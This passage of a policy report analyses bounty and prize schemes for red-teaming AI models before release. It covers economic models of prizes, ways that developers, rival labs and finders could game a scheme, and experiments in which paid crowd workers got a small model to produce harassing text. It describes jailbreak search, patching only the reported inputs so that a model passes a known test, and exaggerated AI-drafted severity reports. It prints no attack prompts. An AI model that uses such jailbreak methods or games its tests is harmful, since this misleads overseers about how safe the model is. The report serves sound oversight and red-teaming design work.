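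A regulator that wants evidence about an AI model should raise the prize as flaws become less likely. In the large-crowd version of the planted-flaw model, if testing halves the chance that a flaw exists, the organiser has to double the prize to keep the same number of people searching. A company trying to save money would cut the prize when flaws are unlikely, which is when the regulator needs a strong search to confirm that the testing worked.

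Gal-Or and colleagues also find that a company running an invitation-only programme should invite fewer experts than there are criminals, since each extra competitor discourages the others. Their formula gives about five experts for ten criminals. In their basic model, a company with a bounty programme releases its software earlier, because outside discovery after launch makes the last weeks of testing less valuable. They caution against relying heavily on this result for companies that are slow to check reports or deploy fixes, but it is a reason for a regulator not to accept a promised bounty in place of testing.

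The formula cannot give the amount of a pre-release prize. Before launch, there are ordinarily no criminals searching for weaknesses, so m is zero and the second part has no value. The benefit of finding a weakness at that stage comes from preventing later harm. For pre-release prizes, the formula is useful mainly for showing whether each quantity raises or lowers the bounty.

Entry rules can undo much of what a prize achieves. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) extends this model to include the burden on experts of taking part, such as paying a deposit or proving that a bug works, which criminals don't face. In its main example, increasing this burden cuts the number of experts from about 26 to 9. Those who remain search harder, and each one's chance of winning rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, but the group finds less overall. An organiser that watched only the success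 rate per finder would conclude that the rule had worked. Background checks, secrecy agreements and secure terminals would impose a similar burden in a pre-release scheme, and its prizes would have to compensate for it.

### How well the models fit AI

*Crowdsearch* extends its model to several objects but assumes that their expected number is finite. An AI model's weaknesses have no practical limit. Even for ordinary software, *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) cites a rule of thumb that reducing the chance of failure to one in a billion takes about a billion tests, so someone with enough resources can always find more bugs. An organiser that pays for every valid jailbreak could therefore keep paying indefinitely. The economic models fit better if the organiser defines the object as the first success of a stated kind, such as a universal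 jailbreak for weapons questions that a single person can find within 100 hours.

An endless supply of weaknesses also makes finders less likely to discover the ones that criminals would use. Oyama and colleagues cite RAND Corporation research in which two parties had a less than 1% chance of finding the same software flaw over 90 days and about a 40% chance over 14 years. A six-week search before launch is at the short end of that range, so it protects users mainly if the developer can turn each report into a fix for the whole class of attack. The novelty reward that Rehse and his co-authors propose would help by spreading finders over more classes.

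Success with an AI model is also a matter of degree. An input may work three times in ten, or get an answer that is only somewhat useful to an attacker. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured rate of harm depends on the scoring rule and the testing procedure as well as on the model, so an organiser can change the rate without changing the model. A prize needs a threshold for success, and the threshold affects the search. If an input must succeed in half of all attempts, a finder whose input works 40% of the time has good reason to keep improving it, but no reason once it reaches 51%. A reward that rises with severity avoids this sudden loss of incentive, but it makes the validator's job harder.

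The most serious mismatch concerns who sets the prize, because in all of these models the payer weighs the prize against its own gain. In the example of the very large crowd, the lowest cost is $5,000 and each searcher has a 50% chance of success. If a missed weakness would cost Alder $100,000, the best prize for Alder is about $25,600, and finders miss the weakness 10% of the time. If the damage to everyone, including Alder, is $1 million, the best prize for everyone together is about $46,500, and finders miss the weakness 1% of the time. Alder's choice is sensible for itself but leaves the public with ten times the risk of a miss. Gal-Or and colleagues call their analysis firm-centric and leave users' losses for later work. A regulator should therefore either set the prize itself or make the developer liable for the wider harm.

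Even then, money may do less than the models suggest, since software bounty records indicate that higher pay alone brings in few extra people.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

Suppose an organiser offers $1 million for a universal jailbreak and nobody submits a valid one in six weeks. This is reassuring only to the extent that somebody would probably have claimed the prize if the model were weak.

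Kaur puts this into a formula. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a single failed campaign divides the odds by nine. If an unsafe model misbehaves once in a thousand prompts and a safe one half as often, a tester using a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without any misbehavior to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign would also succeed against 90% of safe models, its failure doesn't change the odds.

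This is the best theoretical case for prizes, because skilled finders adapt their attacks and can be far more informative than a standard test. What a regulator should conclude also depends heavily on its starting belief. Finders nearly always break frontier models, so a regulator might reasonably begin 90% sure that Alder's model has a universal jailbreak of the kind the prize describes. Suppose the prize attracts a search that would find such a jailbreak 95% of the time, and that the organiser never approves a false report. After six weeks without an approved report, the regulator should still be 31% sure that the jailbreak exists. That figure would be 8% if the search had a 99% chance of success, and 86% if only one person like Ines looked, with a 30% chance of success.

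A $1 million prize that nobody claims is weak evidence that finding a jailbreak costs that much, because a finder who expects a one-in-ten chance of being first will spend at most $100,000. The prize may also go unclaimed because people haven't heard of it or don't trust the organiser to pay, because the rules exclude the method that works, or because somebody found a jailbreak and kept it. Or finders may have gone elsewhere. On the bug bounty platform HackerOne, Maillart and colleagues found that the chance of discovering another bug in a programme fell faster than the reward for it rose, which gave people good reason to move on to newer programmes.

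A regulator can rule out some explanations for a lack of reports if the organiser required finders to record their effort. Planted flaws also help. If nobody reported even an easy one, the lack of reports about real weaknesses is almost no evidence that there are none. If several finders independently reported a hard one, the regulator can at least say that competent people searched to that depth and found no universal jailbreak. This indicates how much effort an attack takes, but only for the version tested and for attackers with similar skills and tools.

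## Theory of how developers, rivals and finders could game a scheme

The economic models of prizes assume that finders report what they find and that developers and validators keep to the rules. Each can sometimes gain by holding back, exaggerating or making a private deal. A reward can also defeat its purpose even if nobody cheats.

### Paying only for catches

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments license private firms to regulate AI companies. (Hadfield works at Johns Hopkins University and Clark at Anthropic.) The government would set the required result, and every AI company would have to hire a licensed firm to make sure it is achieved. In one example, the firms do red teaming, and a panel of experts licenses only those whose testing justifies high confidence that a model does not help terrorists make biological weapons. Developers could switch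 firms, so the firms would compete on price and efficiency, and the threat of losing their licences would maintain the quality of their work.

The government might also pay these firms, since good testing tools are expensive. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways to pay them, using a model from evolutionary game theory in which players gradually copy whoever earns more. A regulator can invest in good tools, lose $1 million (the model has no currency, so the dollars are illustrative) and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or it can do nothing, break even and catch nobody. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before they choose how careful to be. In the main example, skipping safety lets a company work 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60% risk of disaster. A regulator that catches such a company slows it to half the speed of a careful one.

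Under "Bounty Incentives", the government pays $1.2 million for catching unsafe behaviour. Under "Vigilant Incentives", it pays every regulator $1.2 million and takes the money back from any that misses unsafe behaviour. The regulator's net earnings, in millions of dollars, are:

| What companies do | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, idle regulator | Vigilant, good regulator | Vigilant, idle regulator |
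|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always reckless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only if the regulator is good | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. A good regulator makes the companies in that row behave, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses its whole investment. Regulators therefore learn to stay idle, and companies learn that they can be reckless. The $1.2 million bounty is also too small to cover the cost of good tools when every company is reckless. A $2 million bounty would cover it, but no bounty changes the result in the bottom row. Vigilant Incentives change that result because a good regulator earns $200,000 and an idle one has to give its payment back.

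One weakness of Vigilant Incentives is that a regulator that does nothing still keeps the full $1.2 million once companies are careful out of habit (top row). Bova and colleagues find that some regulators do become complacent, and companies can then become reckless again.

The model also assumes that the government discovers every miss. If it discovered only some, idle regulators would keep part of their money. With a payment of $1.2 million, they would earn more than good ones unless the government caught at least 83% of misses. A $2 million payment lowers the threshold to 50%. Bova and colleagues accept that governments would need strong monitoring of their own. The model has fifty AI companies, while the frontier has roughly five. In the journal version, *Both eyes open* (2024), the incentives do less good when there are about ten companies.

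Finders in a prize scheme are unlikely to run out of jailbreaks, because no developer has yet eliminated them. They are more likely to run out of rare and severe weaknesses. If Alder, the invented developer, has fixed all of these, a finder who spends months looking earns nothing and may not come back for the next model, which could be less secure. An organiser that pays for documented searches could reclaim the money if someone later finds a weakness that the search should have caught. The public would do much of this checking for free by attacking the model after launch.

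### A rival that waits

Birch, the rival finder in the Alder case, can gain more than the prize from finding a weakness, because it wins customers each week that Alder's new model is off the market. Being first can be so valuable that competition pushes companies to cut corners on safety, according to a study described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Delaying a rival could be very valuable for the same reason.

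Suppose Birch finds a universal jailbreak three weeks before Alder's launch, and each week without Alder's model is worth $2 million to Birch.

| Birch's choice | What happens | Average value to Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Report now | A $20,000 prize, and a 50% chance that repairs delay the launch by a week | $20,000 + 0.5 × $2 million = $1.02 million |
| Wait until after launch | A 60% chance that nobody else reports it first, then a 50% chance that the regulator withdraws the model for three weeks | 0.6 × 0.5 × 3 × $2 million = $1.8 million |

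Birch would gain $780,000 more by waiting than by reporting, and Alder's users would remain exposed in the meantime. To make reporting the better choice, the organiser would have to raise the prize above $800,000. A fine for withholding could also work, but if Birch had only a 20% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $3.9 million.

A three-week withdrawal is realistic, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was offline from June 12 to July 1, 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and at their urging he told the Treasury secretary. The government imposed export controls the next day. A person close to Anthropic, cited in *US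 saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026), said the government had tested the model before release and approved it.

The weakness may have been minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in tests, weaker models found the same software flaws and every model tried could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it names the models, so others can check.

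Nothing suggests that Amazon was trying to hurt Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and Jassy told the Treasury secretary that he was worried about every developer's models. Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown* reports that Amazon would not confirm the conversations, and that White House adviser David Sacks said officials acted only after Anthropic's chief executive refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A hostile company could still learn from the case how much damage a finding can do after launch.

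MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports Anthropic's objection that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if regulators applied that standard to everyone. A more measured response after launch would also discourage rivals from waiting until then to reveal weaknesses. If the regulator gave developers a fixed time for repairs and withdrew models only for the worst weaknesses, Birch's chance of forcing a withdrawal might fall from 50% to 20%. Waiting would then be worth $720,000 to Birch, less than reporting.

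The organiser can also log everything finders do on its terminals, which would show whether Birch got forbidden answers and did not report them. But Birch could work out the trick on its own model and rely on it carrying over to Alder's. Many flaws do carry over, as Longpre and Appel point out, which gives Birch a reason to repair its own model before disclosing the flaw.

Other finders may be the best protection against delayed reports. In the example, Birch should report at once if the chance of the weakness staying secret is below 34%. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a paper on how developers should release powerful models, argues that AI agents can now find the same software vulnerability independently and cheaply. If that also holds for jailbreaks, Birch's weakness would not stay secret for long, though criminals would have the same tools.

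### Rivals that go easy on each other

Now suppose Alder and Birch test each other's models at every release. Finding a weakness is worth $1 million to the finder, counting the prize and the benefit of delaying a rival, and costs the model's developer $3 million. If both search hard and each finds one weakness, each loses a net $2 million per round. If neither searches, neither loses anything.

In a single round, each company would search, because doing so earns it $1 million whatever the other does. Over many rounds, a company that breaks the truce gains $1 million once and then loses $2 million in every later round. Let G be the gain from finding a weakness, L the loss from having one found, and δ the value of a dollar in the next round relative to a dollar now. The truce can last if

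δ ≥ G ÷ L

Here G ÷ L is one third, and most companies value next year's money far above that. They don't even need to talk. Each can see that the other's reports have dried up and respond in kind. (Some makers of generic drugs have gone further and struck explicit deals with the companies whose patents they were challenging.)

A larger prize can break the truce, but the increase must be much bigger if the developer pays for each finding. If δ is 0.9, G must exceed $2.7 million, so a government would have to add more than $1.7 million to the prize. If the developer pays, the increase raises L as well as G, so the prize has to grow by more than $17 million. Rivals' prizes should therefore come from public funds or from a pool that the developer has paid in advance and cannot get back.

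Rival developers might go easy on each other's models to avoid retaliation. Independent finders don't have that reason to hold back, so a scheme that admitted only rivals would be much easier to neutralise. The organiser could also keep finders' names from the developer so that it would not know whom to punish, although it might guess if there were only four rivals. If a rival's experts missed a planted flaw that independent finders reported within a day, the organiser would have good reason to suspect that the experts weren't trying. An open agreement between the companies would fall under antitrust law. According to Just Security, fear of that law already deters developers from working together on safety, so the organiser would also have to spell out which contacts are allowed.

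### Rivals that obstruct or copy

A rival could overwhelm the validator with worthless reports. If each report takes six hours to check, two people working 40 hours a week would get through 80 in six weeks. If Birch, the rival, used AI to write 400 plausible but worthless reports, checking them all would take 30 weeks. If Alder, the developer, could not launch until the validator had settled every report, its launch would be delayed by 24 weeks. If Alder could launch anyway and the checkers picked reports at random, a real jailbreak reported by Ines, an independent finder, would have about a 20% chance of being checked within the six weeks.

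A refundable deposit would not stop this. At $500 per report, Birch would lose $200,000 on 400 reports, far less than it gains from a single week's delay. Limiting each finder to five unsettled reports would work better if the organiser checked identities, so that Birch couldn't register eighty finders. But a finder who had discovered ten real weaknesses would have to wait to report half of them.

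Birch's testers could learn early what Alder's model can do, and they could also collect its answers to train Birch's own model, a form of copying known as distillation. The organiser could stop them from keeping the answers and limit how many requests they send. Both rules make the search less thorough, and the request limit does the most harm where success rates are low, because finders then need many attempts.

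### Developers that lean on finders

Rehse and his co-authors wanted developers to have an incentive to test in-house, but that incentive is weaker than it looks. Alder's staff can deal with a weakness for $12,000. A finder's report costs Alder $20,000, but Alder pays only if somebody reports the weakness. If finders catch half of the weaknesses, relying on them costs Alder an average of $10,000 per weakness, and the weaknesses they miss reach the public. Alder would test for itself only if each report cost it more than $24,000, or more than $60,000 if finders catch one weakness in five.

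A regulator could charge a developer more for each finding than it pays the finder. It could also require the developer to file its own test results before outsiders start. If finders then reported easy weaknesses that weren't in the file, the regulator could see that the developer had searched carelessly.

A developer that chooses its finders can pick ones who are unlikely to embarrass it. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) finds that developers decide who gets into their access programmes and can favour research that is less commercially threatening.

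Developers can also train a model to pass a known test. If Alder receives every input that finders used, it can teach the model to refuse those inputs without fixing the underlying weakness. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic trained a filter to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The filter stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure is weak evidence of how well it would stop techniques nobody has reported yet, though the filter may have been a sensible response to one report.

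The validator could hold back some of the finders' inputs to test the repair. Suppose finders submit ten inputs that exploit the same gap. Alder gets six to work from, and the validator tests the repaired model on the other four. If the repair stops all six but only one of the four, Alder has patched the examples without closing the gap. The validator should also test harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first test.

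Test prompts and methods need to be kept secret, even though this makes results harder for the public to check. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which describes an industry test of how well models resist jailbreaks, warns that the more prompts and methods are public, the harder it is to show that developers did not train on them. It recommends publishing overall results and letting affected companies and approved reviewers see the details.

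### Quiet settlements and blackmail

Charging the developer more than the finder receives also gives them a reason to make a private deal. Suppose the charge is $60,000 and the bounty is $20,000. The finder could offer to keep quiet for $40,000, and both would be $20,000 better off. If a report would also delay the launch at a cost to the developer of $2 million, the developer would gain from any deal below $2.06 million. The regulator would never learn of the weakness, and even if the developer repaired it, the record would make the model look harder to break than it was.

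Hanson's Overcoming Bias post on blackmail discusses bounty hunters for ordinary crime who sell their silence to the offender's insurer. He sees several obstacles to such deals. The insurer cannot be sure that other hunters won't find the same evidence. The hunter may be bluffing, or may be recording the conversation to use as proof. Because a hunter can always come back for more money, the insurer would insist on paying in instalments. Hunters would therefore get much less than the fine on average.

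Those obstacles may not be enough before an AI launch. Ines can prove she isn't bluffing by showing Alder the forbidden output. Alder may need her silence for only a few weeks, because after the launch it can repair the model without delaying the release. The chance that someone else will report the same weakness remains a real deterrent, and that chance grows with the number of finders.

Hanson would ban such deals, and most contact between hunters and insurers, if fines have to be much larger than bounties (his example is more than three times as large). Hunters could then no longer warn an insurer about a crime before it happened, a loss he reluctantly accepts. A prize scheme can avoid most of this loss because finders would report to its organiser, which would pass the reports to Alder and sit in on any follow-up questions. Repairs would take a little longer. The organiser could also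 pay finders who prove that a developer offered them money for silence. This would make every such offer risky for Alder, but it would also invite false accusations.

Hanson is relaxed about amateurs who stumble on evidence and sell their silence, partly because they spend little effort on it. This reasoning doesn't apply well to AI model releases. In Hanson's system the offender still pays something, so amateur blackmail discourages crime a little. But a regulator deciding on a release needs the information itself, and loses it whether the seller is an amateur or a professional.

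Finders also need a safe and reliable way to report weaknesses, because a private deal looks more attractive to someone who expects trouble for reporting officially. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers have no such way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks.

### Finders that inflate their reports

Bova and colleagues warn that regulators who earn money only from catches may fake or exaggerate them. A finder can hardly fake a jailbreak if the validator runs the input again, but can make one jailbreak look like many. Suppose a scheme pays $2,000 for a single-topic jailbreak and $20,000 for a universal one. A finder whose input works on fifteen topics could earn $30,000 by reporting each topic separately, instead of $20,000 for a universal jailbreak. A finder could also submit five wordings of one single-topic jailbreak and earn $10,000 instead of $2,000.

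The validator could make one payment for all the inputs that a single repair stops. This would also settle Birch's complaint that Alder's repair for Ines's input did not stop Birch's, because Birch would receive a separate payment. The rule encourages Alder to make broad repairs, since each one merges several reports into one bounty, but Alder could make them so broad that they block harmless requests. Finders would also not be paid until the repair was made.

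A common severity scale would make exaggeration harder. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to obtain. The total score sets a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 whatever its other scores.

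Finders could game the draft scale if prizes were based on it. A jailbreak scores zero for ease of obtaining if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, and full marks if it is already public. That makes sense for deciding how fast to respond, but it would let a finder raise the payment by leaking the method first. An organiser would have to drop that criterion when setting prizes. The organiser should also have someone independent write the final version, because the companies behind the draft are among those it would judge.

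### Validators that depend on the developer

A validator that Alder hires would be tempted to go easy on it, just as a contracted tester would be, and competition for contracts would add to the temptation. Hadfield and Clark recognise that private regulators might help their clients cheat on the government's goals. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were shielded by law from liability for their errors. They also cite the US aviation regulator, whose oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes.

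Hadfield and Clark's main remedy is a government that audits results and is willing to revoke licences. They would also consider limiting each private regulator's market share and making it easier for clients to switch, and they expect competitors to expose one another's cheating. They argue that five or ten private regulators are easier to oversee than a thousand AI companies, but there are only about five companies at the frontier. If three regulators shared those five clients, most would have one or two, and a regulator that lost one could lose half its income. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition is hard to sustain where only two or three companies develop a type of AI.

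As with organisers, the regulator could assign validators itself and pay them from a levy on developers. It could also have a second validator recheck some rejected reports. Suppose a dishonest rejection helps a validator keep a contract worth $300,000, and the regulator rechecks one rejection in ten. The penalty would have to exceed $3 million to deter the dishonest rejection, which is more than a small firm could pay. Revoking the validator's licence would be a more credible threat, but the regulator may hesitate if it has only three validators. It may be better to recheck every rejected report that could delay the launch, since there should be few of them.

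### What the remedies cost

| Problem | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Testers who earn money only from catches stop investing once developers behave | Pay for documented searches and reclaim the money after a miss | The government has to detect most misses itself |
| A rival saves a weakness until after launch | Allow fixed repair time after launch; log all testing | Users stay exposed during some repairs, and the logs miss work done elsewhere |
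| Rivals stop searching each other's models | Pay prizes from public or non-refundable money; admit independent finders | Higher public spending or upfront fees, and more people with access to an unreleased model |
| A rival floods the validator | Limit unsettled reports per finder; check identities | Finders with many real weaknesses have to wait |
| A rival copies the model through its answers | Keep answers on the organiser's terminals; limit requests | Shallower searches |
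| The developer leaves testing to finders | Charge the developer more than the finder receives | More to gain from private settlements |
| The developer repairs only the reported inputs | Hold some inputs back for a second test | The developer has less to work from, and the public cannot check the test |
| The developer buys a finder's silence | Route all contact through the organiser; reward proof of an offer | Slower repairs and some false accusations |
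| A finder splits one weakness into many | Pay once for everything that a single repair stops | Later payment, and a temptation to block harmless requests |
| The validator favours the developer | Have the regulator assign and pay validators; recheck rejections that matter | Scarce experts do some of the work twice |

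## Controlled experiments on paid red-teamers

The economists Rehse, Valet and Walter tested one part of their proposal, the extra reward for novelty, in two online experiments in April and July 2025. Walter's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), reports the final findings. The economists preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses for both experiments. They expected the novelty reward to improve the red-teamers' results, but on average the results got worse.

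### How the experiments worked

The economists recruited 521 people for the first experiment and 554 for the second through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Each person held three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model from 2023, and tried to make it produce harassing text. The economists chose this model because its safeguards are loose. With a frontier model, too few people might have succeeded to allow a comparison.

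Software graded every reply immediately. A moderation tool from OpenAI scored how harassing it was, from 0 to 1. Another program converted the reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored its novelty, also from 0 to 1, as its distance from the most similar reply that anyone in the same group had obtained in another chat. If someone had already got the model to write an insulting tweet about a group of people, a second such tweet would score low on novelty and an insulting chant would score higher.

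Participants were assigned at random. The control group saw only the harm score and earned a bonus for each chat proportional to the chat's highest harm score. The novelty group saw both the harm and novelty scores, and its bonus was proportional to the chat's highest product of the two, which Walter calls novelty-weighted harassment.

Multiplying by a fraction also cuts people's pay. Suppose the full bonus is £1 and a reply scores 0.6 for harm and 0.4 for novelty. The control group would earn 60p for it and the novelty group 24p. If the novelty group did worse, the lower pay might be the reason. The economists therefore made the novelty score run from 1 to 2 in the second experiment. The novelty group would then earn 84p for the same reply, and could never earn less than the control group for any reply. If the novelty group did worse in both experiments, low pay could not be the whole explanation.

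The new scale also weakened the incentive to be novel. Raising the novelty score from 0.4 to 0.5 increased the bonus by 25% in the first experiment, but the equivalent step from 1.4 to 1.5 increased it by only 7% in the second. Someone in the second experiment could have ignored novelty and still earned at least as much as an equally successful person in the control group.

### What happened

The economists took the reply with the highest combined score from each chat and averaged the results by person. The table shows novelty on the original scale for both experiments.

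| Average | First experiment, control | First experiment, novelty group | Second experiment, control | Second experiment, novelty group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty score | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Combined score | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Messages per chat | 9.3 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

The novelty group's combined score was 22% lower in the first experiment and 19% lower in the second. Its replies were barely more novel and much less harmful.

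The drop in harm is unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop in the combined score is less certain. If the reward had no effect, a difference in the combined score at least this large, in either direction, would arise about 5% of the time in the first experiment and 7% in the second. Walter calls both results significant, though the second misses the usual 5% threshold. In the second experiment, the gap also nearly disappeared among the last 5% of replies (0.104 against 0.110). The experiments are therefore good evidence that this reward did not help, but weaker evidence that it did damage.

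Lower effort may explain part of the first result, since the novelty group sent 9% fewer messages per chat, but it can't explain the second, where the groups sent about the same number. Bonuses seem to have had little influence on effort in the first experiment, because the novelty group earned on average less than a third as much in bonuses as the control group and still sent nearly as many messages.

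In a 2025 draft, Rehse and colleagues counted the first experiment as a gain in efficiency, because the novelty group produced more combined harm per pound of bonus. The dissertation treats this as a by-product of the pay formula. That seems right, since a payer could also have saved money by cutting the control group's bonus. In the second experiment, the novelty group produced less combined harm and was paid more.

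Walter thinks pursuing two goals at once divided people's attention. The economists used an AI model to sort the participants' messages by type of approach, and the control group usually got more harmful replies than the novelty group with the same approach. The novelty score also gave people little guidance, because a low score showed that others had already tried something similar but not what to try instead.

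A more serious problem for regulation is that the score measured what a reply was about, while regulators care more about how the finder got past the safeguards. In the first experiment, average novelty was similar for every type of approach (0.33 to 0.43), but average harm was 0.19 to 0.35 for the common, blunt approaches and reached 0.58 for a rarer, indirect one. Under this score, an old trick applied to a new subject earns more than a new trick that produces a familiar insult. An organiser that wants to find new classes of weakness would need a validator that compares methods.

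### A floor on seriousness, and the choice of finders

The novelty reward looks better without the barely harmful replies. The next table gives the average combined score of replies above a minimum level of harm. Bold marks cases where the novelty group did better by more than chance would easily explain.

| Minimum harm score | First experiment, control | First experiment, novelty group | Second experiment, control | Second experiment, novelty group |
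|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.172 | **0.197** | 0.183 | 0.181 |
| 0.25 | 0.241 | **0.269** | 0.252 | 0.245 |
| 0.50 | 0.310 | **0.330** | 0.315 | 0.317 |
| 0.75 | 0.381 | 0.387 | 0.365 | **0.383** |

The novelty group's serious replies were also more novel in seven of the eight comparisons. Walter concludes that the reward mainly increased the number of duds, and advises organisers to pay for novelty only above a minimum level of harm.

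This is sensible advice, but the economists did not test it as a payment rule. The novelty reward affected which replies passed the minimum, so comparing only those replies is no longer a fair randomized comparison. The averages also don't reflect how many serious replies each group found. If a control group found 40 with an average score of 0.31 and a novelty group found 32 with an average of 0.33, the control group would have the higher total (12.4 against 10.6).

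A regulator could reward the two goals at different times, though nobody has tried this. In the invented Alder case, the validator could first decide whether a weakness is serious enough to count and pay $20,000 if it is. Once the search is over, the validator could add up to $10,000 for a method that nobody else reported. Finders would then have one main target while they search. In the second experiment, too, novelty could raise people's pay but not lower it, and they still did worse, so removing the live score may matter as much as changing the formula.

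A live score could also leak information to rivals. Birch, the rival finder, could try many kinds of attack on Alder's model and learn from low novelty scores which ones had already worked for other finders.

The economists also split the participants at the median bonus. The top half produced nearly all of the combined score, and the novelty group did no better than the control group in either half. Walter infers that recruiting skilled people matters more than fine-tuning the reward. This pattern is partly circular, because the economists calculated bonuses from the same harm scores they then added up. Some people in the top half may also have been lucky, since each person had only three chats. An organiser needs to know whether the same people would do well again, and could find out by giving applicants a qualifying test on an older model.

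### From crowd workers to professional finders

These experiments differ greatly from a pre-release scheme. Participants earned roughly £4 in the first and £6 in the second for about half an hour's work, while a single prize in the Alder case is $20,000. They also received a fixed payment for taking part, so the experiments did not test whether prizes attract finders, which is the main subject of the economic models.

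The experiments covered one weakly guarded model and one kind of harm, which software could grade almost instantly. A validator who has to ask a chemist whether an answer is dangerous could not supply live scores. Frontier models are much harder to break, so even fewer people would probably account for most of the successes. The effect of novelty pay on professionals is harder to predict, because they may be able to pursue two goals at once or use AI agents whose attention isn't divided in the same way.

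### Rewarding several goals at once

Other laboratory experiments suggest that paying people does not reliably make them more original. Charness and Grieco's *Creativity and Incentives* compared "closed" tasks, which have goals or constraints set in advance, with "open" ones, which have none. According to Quartz's *Can you pay people to be more creative?*, 328 people did tasks such as writing a story with certain words (closed) or describing a future society (open), and some could win $9 for the most creative work. Competing for money increased creativity only in the closed tasks, while being ranked against peers increased it in both.

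Red teaming is in between, with a fixed goal and unlimited ways of reaching it. If these results carry over to red teaming, a prize for a universal jailbreak on weapons questions should motivate finders better than a prize for anything worrying. A leaderboard might also help, and it could list finders by pseudonym if their identities have to stay secret.

Paying for quantity may produce more original work than paying for originality. Sarrazin (2026), in *Incentives and Creativity in Groups*, had 160 groups of three invent pairs of clue words that would help a stranger guess a target word. Some groups received a flat payment, and others competed for a bonus based on the number, usefulness or originality of their clues. The originality bonus did not make clues more original. The quantity bonus raised the number of clues and their average originality, and produced the most clues that were both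 highly original and useful. Sarrazin suggests that people may not know what counts as original, and that they find original ideas by trying many things.

Earlier studies do not agree on how to combine rewards. Sarrazin describes a 2024 study by Laske and colleagues in which paying for every idea worked at least as well as weighting the payment by quality or originality, and a small 2008 study by Kachelmeier and colleagues in which adding a creativity reward to a quantity reward lowered output without raising creativity. But Walter reads Laske and Schroeder's *Quantity, Quality and Originality* (2017) as evidence that rewards for several goals produce innovation only when they cover both quantity and originality.

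This research supports a prize scheme that pays a fixed amount for every valid finding above the floor. But Sarrazin's groups could produce clues without taking up a validator's time, whereas reports to a prize scheme would have to be checked, so the organiser would still need a rule against splitting one weakness into many reports.

Sarrazin also found that groups tended to discard their most original ideas when choosing which one to submit, even when they were competing on originality. A limit on unsettled reports would keep the validator from being overwhelmed, but it would force finders to make the same kind of choice. They might hold back their strangest findings, which could be the most useful.

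Paying for originality did work in two preregistered trials with 200 and 400 people. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) asked people to write short stories or camera advertisements, with or without an AI assistant. Among those with the assistant, people paid to stand out from their peers wrote more varied but slightly lower-quality texts than people paid for technical quality, although the difference in variety was clear only in the larger trial. Almost anyone can write an unusual camera advertisement, but many of the crowd workers in the red-teaming experiments could barely get the model to misbehave, so novelty pay may suit red-teamers who can already break the model.

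Walter also suggests having finders explore widely first, then try to get harmful answers in the most promising areas. *On Repeat* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In its experiments with two-part tasks, including a Scrabble game and a simulated lemonade stand, people who alternated between the parts did better than people who finished one before starting the other. Changing the payment rule made no clear difference.

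### AI assistance and the wording of the task

No published controlled experiment appears to have varied the size of the prize for professional red-teamers or compared teams with individuals. Recent studies have varied the help and instructions that testers get.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 students, most of them new to red teaming, attack an AI shopping assistant for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI tools. The tools suggested attacks, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. About half the students started with the tools. The average success rate was 4.0% alone and 14.2% with the tools, a much bigger difference than either pay formula produced in the economists' experiments, though the targets and measures differ. Even so, 35 students never succeeded, with or without the tools. Similarly, the lower half of participants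 in the economists' experiments contributed almost nothing.

With the tools, students tried an average of 3.3 types of attack each, up from 2.5, but as a group they had already tried every type without help. AI assistance led more students to try the rarer types. Six students said the suggestions had narrowed their own later attempts.

The tools also affected the reports. The AI detector flagged a failure in 89% of the assisted attempts, although only 16% of those attempts counted as successful. When it flagged a failure, students chose the same category as the detector 96% of the time, and they submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. They rated 43% of assisted attempts as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of unassisted ones. Validators should therefore expect exaggerated reports even from honest finders, and grade severity without seeing the finder's rating.

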